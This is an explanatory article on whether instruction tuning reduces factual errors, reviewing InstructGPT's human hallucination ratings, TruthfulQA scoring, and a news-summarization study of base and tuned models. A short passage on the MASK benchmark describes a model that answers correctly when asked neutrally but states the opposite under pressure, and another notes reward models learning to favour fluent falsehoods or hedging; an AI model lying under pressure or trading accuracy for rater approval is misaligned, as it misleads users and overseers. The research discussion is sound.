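# Factual accuracy of instruction-tuned and base language models as judged by human raters

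## What base and instruction-tuned models are, and what counts as a factual error

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates how probable each possible next word is. Developers usually build one in two phases. They first train it only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model, or tuned model for short. ChatGPT and its competitors run on tuned models. Both kinds write false statements. Researchers have tried to find out whether the second phase makes false statements rarer, often by asking people to mark the errors in a model's output from before and after tuning. The results depend partly on what the researchers count as an error and what they count as an answer.

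### From predicting text to answering requests

The first phase, pretraining, uses a very large body of text, including web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. The finished model writes by selecting a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a recent family of open models from the Allen Institute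 for AI. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

Pretraining optimises for what Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, call linguistic plausibility, meaning only that the words are likely to follow the words before them. It does not favour true sentences over false ones as such. Likely text is often true, which is why a base model can answer questions at all. But even good text contains falsehoods. A textbook may print a wrong solution to show students a common mistake, and a model trained on the textbook also learns to continue text with wrong solutions like that one.

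Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests paired with good answers and continue next-token training on these pairs. A fixed format now marks where the request ends and the reply begins, and training adjusts the weights only to predict the tokens of the reply. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, early tuned models learned from roughly 13,000 examples written by people, while modern ones often learn from millions, some written by other models.

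SFT gives the model examples of good answers, but no information about which of two passable answers is better. Preference training adds that. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into a tuned model, InstructGPT. Their labelers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse reply. A second network, the reward model, then learned to give each reply a score r that predicts the ranking. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, its training minimises

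−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

averaged over all the pairs, where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores amount to a prediction of fifty-fifty, and the loss falls as the preferred reply pulls ahead. In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT version. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one directly. Ettinger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which many of the rewards come from answers that a program can check.

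RLHF favors true replies to the extent that the people ranking them notice and prefer the truth. If they prefer a fluent false reply to a clumsy true one, the reward model learns that preference too.

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, as Laubrock (2026) describes it in *Represented but misread*, a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and tuning mainly teaches it the format and style of a response. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, gives a similar account. It says that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and that it took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Tuning took a larger share of elapsed time for the largest Olmo 3 model, about nine days against 47 for everything before it, though the nine days include repeated runs in search of good settings. If the hypothesis is right,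 tuning could still change the number of factual errors a good deal, by changing which of its stored facts and half-facts a model writes down.

The line between the phases has also blurred. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data into the later part of Olmo 3's base training, and *FineInstructions* (2026) turns ordinary documents into pairs of instructions and answers for use in pretraining itself. Web text also now contains a lot of writing by tuned models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively "clean" because more recent base models may have learned from other models' output. A base model from 2025 may have been trained on many assistant-style answers that one from 2020 was not. Chan and colleagues accept that the boundary is fuzzy but think the distinction still holds, because developers select tuning data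 for correct answers and do not remove wrong ones from pretraining data. The developers of Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026) have made comparison easier by releasing a copy of the model from each major stage, so anyone can test the same model before and after tuning.

### The same words as text and as a request

A base model predicts how a text continues, and the line "Who was the first person to walk on the moon?" could continue in many ways. If it opens a quiz, another question is a natural next line. It could also be the title of a magazine article, a forum question followed by a joke, or a question followed by "Neil Armstrong". The base model assigns some probability to each of these. A tuned model receives the line in a format that marks it as a request, and in its tuning data, requests are followed by replies.

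Real base models drift in this way. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well start writing similar phrases. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) lists gravity, relativity and the Big Bang among the subjects it might turn to. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". InstructGPT's reply to the same request began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

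Drift can make it unclear whether an output should count as an error. Chan and colleagues imagine a base model that continues a multiple-choice question with option C and then, as a textbook might, explains why C is incorrect. A program that grades only the letter would record an error, even though the model goes on to reject that answer. They call the general problem the instruction-following confound. When a base model's output is wrong, the model may lack the knowledge, or the output may not have been an attempt to answer the question. Their argument concerns tests of reasoning, but it applies to factual questions with little change.

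### True of the world, or true to the source

Raters can judge a statement's factuality, meaning whether it is true of the world, or its faithfulness, meaning whether the text given to the model supports it. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a failure of factuality with a model that names Charles Lindbergh as the first person to walk on the moon. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates a failure of faithfulness with a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article said that the regulator approved it in 2019.

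A summary can be faithful but false if it repeats a wrong year from the article, and it can be true but unfaithful if it adds a correct detail that the article doesn't contain. Whether a study measures faithfulness or truth depends largely on its tasks. In a closed-domain task, such as summarization, the answer should contain only what is in the input, so raters look for added information. In closed-book question answering, the model has no document and cannot search, so raters can only check its answer against facts about the world.

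"Hallucination" is a looser term that roughly means a statement the model made up, and its definition varies between studies. Ouyang and colleagues use it for made-up information in closed-domain tasks, which makes it a measure of faithfulness. *HalluScore* (2026) includes both kinds of failure but counts wrong answers that express doubt as plain errors instead. Under that rule, a model that hedges more would show fewer hallucinations even if it gave just as many wrong answers.

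A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Ouyang and colleagues draw this distinction and report only on truthfulness, because measuring honesty would require comparing the model's output with its "belief", and they had no way to infer beliefs from what they call a big black box.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, later proposed a way to address this problem. They treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief, then check whether the model contradicts it when a prompt pressures it to state something false. One proposition they test is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A model that answers correctly when simply asked but writes the opposite in a press release is accurate but dishonest. If a model instead gives the same wrong answer in both places, it is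 honest, though inaccurate.

Researchers can also train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. Laubrock notes that a model may represent one thing internally and output another. Where neither approach is available, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as operationally undefined. A rater who looks up whether a reply is true does not learn whether the model was honest, and so marks a lie and a mistake the same way.

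### Right, wrong and unanswered

A reply to a factual question can be correct, incorrect or an abstention. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SimpleQA test, provides commonly used definitions. A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. Otherwise it is "not attempted". In the paper's example, the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. Weghorst plus a tentative mention of Virgil van Dijk is incorrect. A suggestion to look it up online counts as not attempted.

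An abstention in this sense need not be a refusal. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) stresses that it is the grader's judgement of what a reply contains, not something the model declares. A base model that responds to a question with three more questions also counts as abstaining, though not out of caution. Long replies make the judgement harder. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found that graders disagreed over replies that gave the right answer and then added extra information.

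The third outcome can greatly affect how two models compare. As an invented example, suppose a base model and its tuned version are given the same 100 questions.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 55 |
| Incorrect | 25 | 40 |
| Abstention | 35 | 5 |
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 61.5% | 57.9% |

The tuned model is right more often. It also makes 15 more errors, and when it does answer it is slightly less likely to be right. All three statements are true at once, so "fewer factual errors" has no single meaning until someone names the measure. (In long answers, which may contain dozens of claims, the counterpart of the last row is factual precision, the share of the claims that are correct or supported.)

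The totals also don't show what tuning changed. The tuned model may give the same 40 right and 25 wrong answers as before and answer 30 more questions, half of them correctly. In that case, its knowledge may not have changed, only how often it answers. But the totals could be the same if tuning had corrected some old answers and made others wrong.

A single score can't settle the comparison, because every such score depends on how much an abstention is worth. Wei and colleagues discuss two scores. The first is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table. It puts the tuned model ahead by 56.4% to 48.5%, but they warn that it can reward guessing. The second gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and −p for an error, so the base model scores 40 − 25p and the tuned model 55 − 40p. They tie on 15 points at p = 1, and the base model wins only if the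 penalty is larger than that.

The right penalty for declining a question depends on the use. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, reports confident errors separately from declined questions because a system can pass a declined question to a human. *Composition Collapse* (2026) instead scores a declined question as incorrect if it asks for a real-world fact that the model could have learned in training. Under that rule, the base model in the example has 60 errors and the tuned model has 45, which reverses their ranking by number of errors.

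### Asking both models fairly

The base model's 35 abstentions also depend on the prompt. The usual way to get more answers out of a base model is a few-shot prompt, which shows several worked examples before the real question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically used between 10 and 100 examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. The examples don't change the model's weights, but they make an answer the most likely continuation of the text. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples. Brown and colleagues say this is sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person may not be able to tell what form of answer the instruction calls for.

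Chan and colleagues point out that a model given a few-shot prompt may copy surface features of the examples, such as their format or how often each answer occurs. If every example ends in a confident answer, the model may also be less likely to abstain by writing "I don't know".

This leaves no neutral way to compare the two models. Asking both a bare question favours the tuned model, which was trained on such requests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also compared the models on prompts that users had submitted to GPT-3. They also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix meant to get it to follow instructions, choosing the best one found after two of them had each spent an hour searching. But if only the base model gets examples, a difference in errors reflects the prompt as well as the training. Giving both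 models examples avoids this problem but tests the tuned model in a way that few people use it. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of factual knowledge, used only tuned models so that poor question answering would not confound its results, but a study of what tuning changed needs the base model too.

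## The InstructGPT study and its human ratings of made-up facts

The claim that tuning reduces factual errors comes largely from the InstructGPT study, which OpenAI released in January 2022. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors judge outputs from GPT-3 and from InstructGPT, the models they had tuned from it. They reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These models are almost five years old, and the figures cover a narrower kind of error than the claim does. A second result, on the TruthfulQA test, was smaller when people scored the answers instead of a program.

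### The contractors and their two jobs

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. In a screening test, the researchers checked how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual, violent or political, for example) and which model outputs were better. They also graded the candidates' own replies to sensitive prompts, and asked the candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. No part of the test dealt specifically with spotting factual errors. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, 17 had a university degree.

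These people produced the training data by writing example answers (called demonstrations) for supervised fine-tuning and ranking outputs for the reward model. They also carried out the main evaluation of the finished models. The researchers trained them, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT was therefore trained on rankings that favoured helpfulness and then graded by a stricter standard of truth.

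Most of the prompts came from customers, who had typed them into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. The test set had 3,196 prompts, all from customers whose prompts the researchers had not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights. At each size they compared plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix described earlier, a model with supervised fine-tuning only, and two models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. One of these, PPO, is named after the learning algorithm. For the other, PPO-ptx, the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to limit the damage to the model's other abilities. "InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx.

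Contractors scored each output's quality from 1 to 7, answered a list of yes/no questions about it, and then ranked all the outputs for the same prompt. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3 had its few-shot prefix. Part of the advantage therefore came from GPT-3's failure to follow instructions without the prefix.

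### The label on the form

The 21% and 41% figures come from a yes-or-no label that reads only "Hallucination". The excerpt from the rating instructions that Ouyang and colleagues print does not define the word, which they use only for made-up information in closed-domain tasks.

The closest guidance in the excerpt is that a truthful output "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user", with three examples. A summary should not include details that are missing from the input. An output should not state clear falsehoods, such as that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. If the input asks why she went to jail, the output should correct the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear".

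Only the first example matches the hallucination label. The other two concern facts about the world. They could affect a contractor's quality score or ranking, but the study did not separately count false statements about the world in replies to customers, so its headline figures measure only faithfulness.

This narrow definition lets contractors check a summary against the source at hand, without outside research. Contractors generally skipped prompts that called for expertise they lacked, so the ratings are probably weak evidence about specialist material.

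The rankings are a poor substitute for a count of errors. Contractors usually had to rank the more truthful output higher, unless the other output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. A contractor following these rules could rank an output with a small factual error above one with none.

### What the 21% and 41% figures cover

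Contractors marked 11.8% of the test set's prompts as closed-domain, or about 380 prompts if every prompt got this annotation. In the dataset for the reward model, they marked 19.4% of the training prompts as closed-domain. They also sorted that dataset's prompts by use. Summarization made up 4.2%, closed question answering 2.6% and information extraction 1.9%, or only 8.7% in total, so the contractors must have counted other tasks as closed-domain too, perhaps rewriting or classifying a supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues name summarization and closed-domain question answering as examples but give no full list.

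On any of these counts, the headline figures leave out most of what customers asked. They exclude open factual questions such as "Who built the statue of liberty?", a category that made up 12.4% of the prompts sorted by use. InstructGPT could still make things up when it had no source text. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. That answer would not count towards the 21%, because the prompt has no source text to contradict.

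OpenAI dropped the restriction in its announcement, writing that the InstructGPT models "make up facts less often". Many readers probably took this to mean facts in general. The models that customers could use were updated versions of the ones in the study. OpenAI had trained these versions on the same human feedback, but with a slightly different method.

The figures also combine all three model sizes because there were too few ratings to treat each size separately in the main results. The 21% is therefore not the rate for the largest InstructGPT model, which has more than 100 times as many weights as the smallest.

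The instruction-following confound affects these figures too, because GPT-3 often did not attempt the task. One prompt that Ouyang and colleagues reproduce contains a news passage about US unemployment and asks for two bullet points, one on a positive trend and one on a negative trend. GPT-3 instead continued the article, adding statistics and an economist's quotation that were not in the passage. A contractor would be right to mark this as made-up information, but that rating is weak evidence of how faithfully GPT-3 summarizes.

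InstructGPT wrote two bullet points. One stated that recent job gains had been greater than in prior months, though the passage said the pace of gains had slowed. Even the contractor's demonstration misstates the earlier number of weekly jobless claims as 860,000, when the passage gives 866,000.

The fall from 41% to 21% therefore reflects that InstructGPT attempted the right task more often, as the contractors' other labels confirm. InstructGPT may also have kept closer to the source when it did so. Separating the two effects would require the hallucination rate among outputs that attempted the task, but the study reports only the overall rate. A comparison with the few-shot version of GPT-3 would also be fairer than the headline comparison with plain GPT-3.

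### Supervised fine-tuning alone had the lowest rate

OpenAI included a table in its announcement with a column for the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. These are its figures for made-up information and for TruthfulQA, converted to percentages:

| | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
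| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

According to the contractors' labels, supervised fine-tuning alone cut the rate of made-up information by about four-fifths. InstructGPT, which also had preference training, made up information more than twice as often as the model with only supervised fine-tuning.

GPT-3's 41.4% matches the 41% in the paper, so the two documents evidently use the same measure. InstructGPT's 17.2% does not match the paper's 21%, and neither document explains the difference. One guess is that one figure describes PPO and the other PPO-ptx. The announcement's toxicity score for InstructGPT is identical to the paper's score for the largest PPO-ptx model, which counts somewhat against this. OpenAI may also have collected more ratings between the two sets of results. With either figure, InstructGPT's rate is between those of the other two models.

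Length may explain part of the difference from supervised fine-tuning. The contractors' demonstrations had a median length of 39 tokens for customers' prompts and 18 for the contractors' own prompts. A model that imitates them will write short answers. Raters applied the label to a whole output, so a short answer had less room for a made-up detail.

A recipe in the paper's appendix shows how this could happen. The prompt asks for a shopping list, and the contractor's demonstration lists nine ingredients without quantities. InstructGPT's list includes eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef, though the recipe gives no amount for either. A shopper might well find InstructGPT's list more useful. If contractors tended to rank such answers higher while helpfulness was the priority, the reward model would have learned to favour plausible additions. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

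The two models also differ in their supervised training. The supervised model in the table went through the demonstrations 16 times, while InstructGPT started from one that had gone through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. Closed-domain prompts were also more common in the supervised fine-tuning data than in the reward model's training data (27.4% against 19.4%). Preference training is therefore only one of the differences that could explain the increase from 7.8% to 17.2%.

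The contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs overall to those of the supervised model, even though the supervised model made up less information.

Ouyang and colleagues also ran reading tests with fixed answers, which are closed-domain tasks too. In SQuADv2, the model must answer from a passage or reply that the answer is not there. In DROP, it must count, compare or calculate from a passage. Both tests use F1, here a measure of how far the words of the reply overlap with those of the reference answer. These are the scores for the largest models, out of 100:

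| | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 33.3 |

Neither tuned model clearly beat GPT-3 on either test, and both did worse without examples in the prompt. Style may explain part of the loss, since F1 takes points off a correct answer for extra words. Most of the gap disappears when the prompt shows the expected form of answer, which fits this explanation. But these scores provide no evidence that tuning made the models more accurate readers, even if the hallucination rates alone might suggest it did.

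### TruthfulQA, scored by a program and by people

The second piece of evidence, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), concerns facts about the world. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, and one is "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" Base models are vulnerable to such questions because a popular falsehood may be the most likely continuation in text written by people. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. TruthfulQA is a closed-book test of common misconceptions, so a model that scores well may still get obscure names and dates wrong.

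TruthfulQA rates answers on two measures. An answer is truthful if it contains no falsehood, and informative if it gives information relevant to the question. "I have no comment" therefore counts as truthful but not informative. Because a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by giving only answers like this, researchers usually report the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

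Either people or a judge model can score the answers. The judge model is a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings to predict how a person would score a new answer. *Benchmark study 2 TruthfulQA*, a summary of the original paper, reports that the model's judgments of truthfulness matched people's 90–96% of the time.

Human scorers also face awkward decisions. In a 2022 comparison of newer models, Evans, Lin and Hilton found that an Anthropic model often began by offering to look the answer up. The model had no web access, so the offer was technically false. The researchers marked such an answer as false only if it also contained a concrete false claim.

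OpenAI's announcement lists TruthfulQA scores of 41.3% for InstructGPT, nearly twice GPT-3's 22.4%, and 20.6% for supervised fine-tuning. These scores almost certainly come from the judge model. Evans and colleagues note that the late January 2022 version of the InstructGPT paper used automatic scoring. The paper's table of automatic results also includes the 20.6%, as the share of answers from the largest supervised fine-tuned model that were both true and informative. The other two scores are not in that table.

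The automatic results suggest a different conclusion from the 20.6%, which seems to show that supervised fine-tuning made GPT-3 slightly worse. The next table gives these results for the largest models with two prompts. The first prompt shows six example questions with answers, and the second adds an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The shares in the last two columns are calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

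| Model and prompt | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, examples | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| Supervised only, examples | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| InstructGPT, examples | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-3, examples and instruction | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| Supervised only, examples and instruction | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| InstructGPT, examples and instruction | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

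With the instruction, the judge marked 14.8% of the supervised model's answers as false, compared with 56.2% of GPT-3's. The supervised model still scored slightly below GPT-3 on the announcement's measure. The problem is again abstention, since almost two-thirds of the supervised model's answers were true but uninformative.

The instruction to be careful raised InstructGPT's share of false answers from 28.8% to 39.0%, but cut it from 24.5% to 5.6% for the PPO version, which was trained without the added pretraining text. One possible cause is that mixing in pretraining text may bring back unwanted behaviour that the text contains, as Ouyang and colleagues warn. Depending on the prompt, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers between 1.3 times as often as GPT-3 (with examples and the instruction) and 2.7 times as often (with examples only).

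InstructGPT's gains were smaller when people scored the answers. Evans and colleagues had people rate a random subset of its answers and got lower scores than those in the January paper. A later version of the paper includes human ratings, and in it Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement over GPT-3 "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size in the human ratings, although its scores from the judge model for true and informative answers were higher with every prompt (for example, 28.5% to 19.3% with examples only).

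In the acknowledgements of that version, Ouyang and colleagues thank Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated their models' gains. Yet they still write in the introduction that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. That figure is not a human rating and is probably left over from the automatic scores. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they changed it to "more often".

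OpenAI told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this led the reward model to favour hedging, even on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed factors such as the cannonball's weight.

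According to Evans and colleagues, hedged answers in the judge's training data tended to be true, so the judge may have scored InstructGPT's hedged answers as true too often. InstructGPT's long answers also tended to mention relevant facts without asserting them, which could make the answers look informative. A human rater following the guidelines, however, should mark a hedged answer as false if it wrongly claims that something is hard to determine because it depends on several factors.

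GPT-3's score may also be unfairly low, because Lin and colleagues used its largest version to help filter the questions. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the questions that had not gone through this filter. Their PPO models still did significantly better, though the improvement was a couple of percentage points smaller.

TruthfulQA has since become less useful for telling the best models apart. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replaced its multiple-choice versions because a flaw could inflate the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance on the replacement.

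### Raters who had also trained the model

The contractors who judged InstructGPT had also ranked outputs used to train it, so they might have liked its outputs because it had learned their personal tastes. If they overlooked a kind of error when ranking training outputs, the finished model could still have made that error, and they might have overlooked it again.

Ouyang and colleagues addressed the first worry with a second group of contractors, who came from the same two companies but had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6%.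 InstructGPT had evidently learned preferences many contractors shared.

This addresses the second worry less well, because contractors from the same companies may well miss the same errors. The held-out group's results also cover only which outputs they preferred, not how often they found made-up information.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model, yet they marked InstructGPT's outputs as hallucinated more often. This is some evidence that their hallucination labels did not simply reflect which model they liked.

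Ouyang and colleagues do not give an agreement rate for the hallucination label, so how reliably the labelers applied it is unknown. When choosing between outputs, the original contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the held-out labelers 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates "quite high" and compare them with 73% among researchers in an earlier study of summarization. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Even a raw agreement rate for the hallucination label would need a correction for agreement by chance.

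Mistakes of this kind could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether they affect both models equally. Suppose that contractors catch a share s of the outputs that really contain made-up information, and wrongly mark a share f of those that do not. If the true rates for GPT-3 and InstructGPT are p₁ and p₂, the difference between the measured rates is

(p₁ − p₂)(s − f).

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a true difference of 30 percentage points would appear as 21. Random mistakes that are equally common for both models shrink the measured gap, and they could not alone produce a 20-point gap between two equally faithful models. But the measured gap could be larger than the true one if contractors missed a larger share of InstructGPT's made-up facts than of GPT-3's. This is possible because a made-up number in a tidy bullet point is harder to notice than a continuation of the article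 in place of a summary.

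## Independent human ratings of base and tuned models

OpenAI ran the InstructGPT ratings on its own models. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia later made a similar comparison with separately recruited raters. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), these raters judged summaries written by base and tuned models. They found the tuned models' summaries much more faithful to the articles when the prompt contained only an instruction. When the prompt also included five examples, that advantage disappeared on one set of articles and shrank on the other.

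### Ten models and 200 news articles

Zhang and colleagues tested six base models and four tuned ones, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They took 100 articles from each of two standard datasets, CNN/DM and XSUM. CNN/DM contains CNN and Daily Mail stories, and its reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights published with each story. XSUM contains BBC stories, and its reference summaries are the bold sentences that opened each story. The prompt gave the article and asked for a summary of three sentences for CNN/DM or one for XSUM.

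The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned about $15 an hour. Three raters judged each summary. Each rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5 and gave it a yes-or-no label for faithfulness. A model's faithfulness score is the average of these labels, so 0.76 means 76% of the labels were "yes".

All ten models received prompts with five examples, but only OpenAI's six also received prompts without any. These are their faithfulness scores:

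| Model | CNN/DM, no examples | CNN/DM, five examples | XSUM, no examples | XSUM, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million weights | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.26 | not rated |
| Tuned, 350 million | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Tuned, 6.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Tuned, 175 billion | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

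Without examples in the prompt, the largest tuned model scored 0.99 on CNN/DM and 0.97 on XSUM, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for the largest GPT-3. The share of "no" labels fell from 24% to 1% on CNN/DM and from 20% to 3% on XSUM, a steeper fall than OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT. The smallest tuned model also outscored the largest GPT-3 on both datasets, though by only 0.01 on XSUM. Zhang and colleagues concluded that tuning, not size, is the key to summarizing from an instruction alone.

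The paired base and tuned models may differ in more than their tuning. OpenAI had not published the details of the tuned models it was selling, so the researchers inferred the models' sizes and training from their names. The largest tuned model was a second version, released after the one in the InstructGPT paper.

### A summary of an article about a handbag

One of the CNN/DM articles is about a pink Hermès Birkin handbag on sale for £140,000. The largest GPT-3 began its summary by calling this the most expensive handbag in the world, which contradicts the article. It then mentioned that the bag is very exclusive, that experts consider it a good investment, and that the same money would buy an Aston Martin. On a new line, it added "What is the main idea of the article?"

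The tuned model wrote that the bag is on sale for £140,000, is made to measure, is embellished with rubies, and is a collector's item and an investment. Zhang and colleagues judge this summary faithful and coherent. It contains about as many claims as GPT-3's, so in this case the tuned model did not avoid errors just by writing less.

GPT-3's output contains a factual error, and a rater with only a yes-or-no label has to reject the whole summary because of it, although the other claims may be accurate. GPT-3 also kept writing after the summary, adding a question as if the text were a reading exercise. The question asserts nothing, so it should lower the coherence score but not affect the faithfulness label. However, the researchers say that even the largest GPT-3 often ignored the instruction and wrote irrelevant content. As in the InstructGPT ratings, the 0.76 figure therefore combines summaries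 containing errors with outputs that were hardly summaries.

### Five examples in the prompt

For the second test, the researchers put five short articles and their reference summaries in the prompt before the article to be summarized. OpenAI's hallucination figures don't include this comparison, because they cover GPT-3 only without examples in the prompt.

On CNN/DM, adding examples closed the gap between the base and tuned models. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.99 and its tuned counterpart 0.98, and GPT-3 was also ahead by 0.01 or 0.02 at the two smaller sizes. The most striking change was in the 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3, which rose from 0.29 to 0.97. Its weights were the same in both tests, so it could already keep to an article, but without examples the prompt didn't make it clear enough that it should write a summary. Coherence also improved, with the largest GPT-3 rising from 2.65 to 3.95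 out of 5, close to the tuned model's 4.13.

On XSUM, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.69 with examples and the tuned model scored 0.77, both lower than without examples. The examples themselves are the likely cause, because raters gave XSUM's reference summaries a faithfulness score of only 0.37. The dataset's makers used the opening of each BBC story as the reference summary and removed it from the article. If the opening gave a name or place that the rest of the story did not repeat, the reference contains a detail that the remaining text does not support. The detail is probably true, since a BBC journalist wrote it, but a model that copies the pattern will add details of its own.

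Models with more exposure to these references did even worse. Pegasus and BRIO, two older systems trained specifically on such summaries, scored 0.57 and 0.58 on XSUM. Further training can evidently make a model less faithful if the training summaries are unfaithful. Adding five of the reference summaries to the prompt lowered the tuned GPT-3's score by 20 points and the base model's by 11, perhaps because the tuned model started with a higher score.

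It is unclear whether the remaining 8-point gap on XSUM is real. For a score p averaged over 100 articles, the standard error is at most

√(p(1 − p)/100),

or about 0.046 when p is 0.69. Treating the two models' scores as independent, the gap of 8 points is only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The gaps without examples are about five standard errors on CNN/DM and four on XSUM, so chance is a poor explanation for those.

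### What checking against an article can show

Like OpenAI's contractors, the Mechanical Turk raters only had to check a text against its source. Untrained people can do this in a few minutes when the text is three sentences long. Their labels are not evidence of whether the models' statements were true in the real world, because the raters checked only for agreement with the source.

A model can also score well by copying. Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to summarize some of the same articles in about 50 words and had the largest tuned model write summaries of similar length. The passages the model copied from an article averaged 12.1 words, compared with 2.07 for the writers, who paraphrased much more. Mechanical Turk raters gave the writers' summaries a faithfulness score of 0.93, while the tuned model's summaries in the main test averaged 0.98. The model's higher score is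 weak evidence that it understood the news better than the writers did, because paraphrasing creates chances for small errors that copying avoids.

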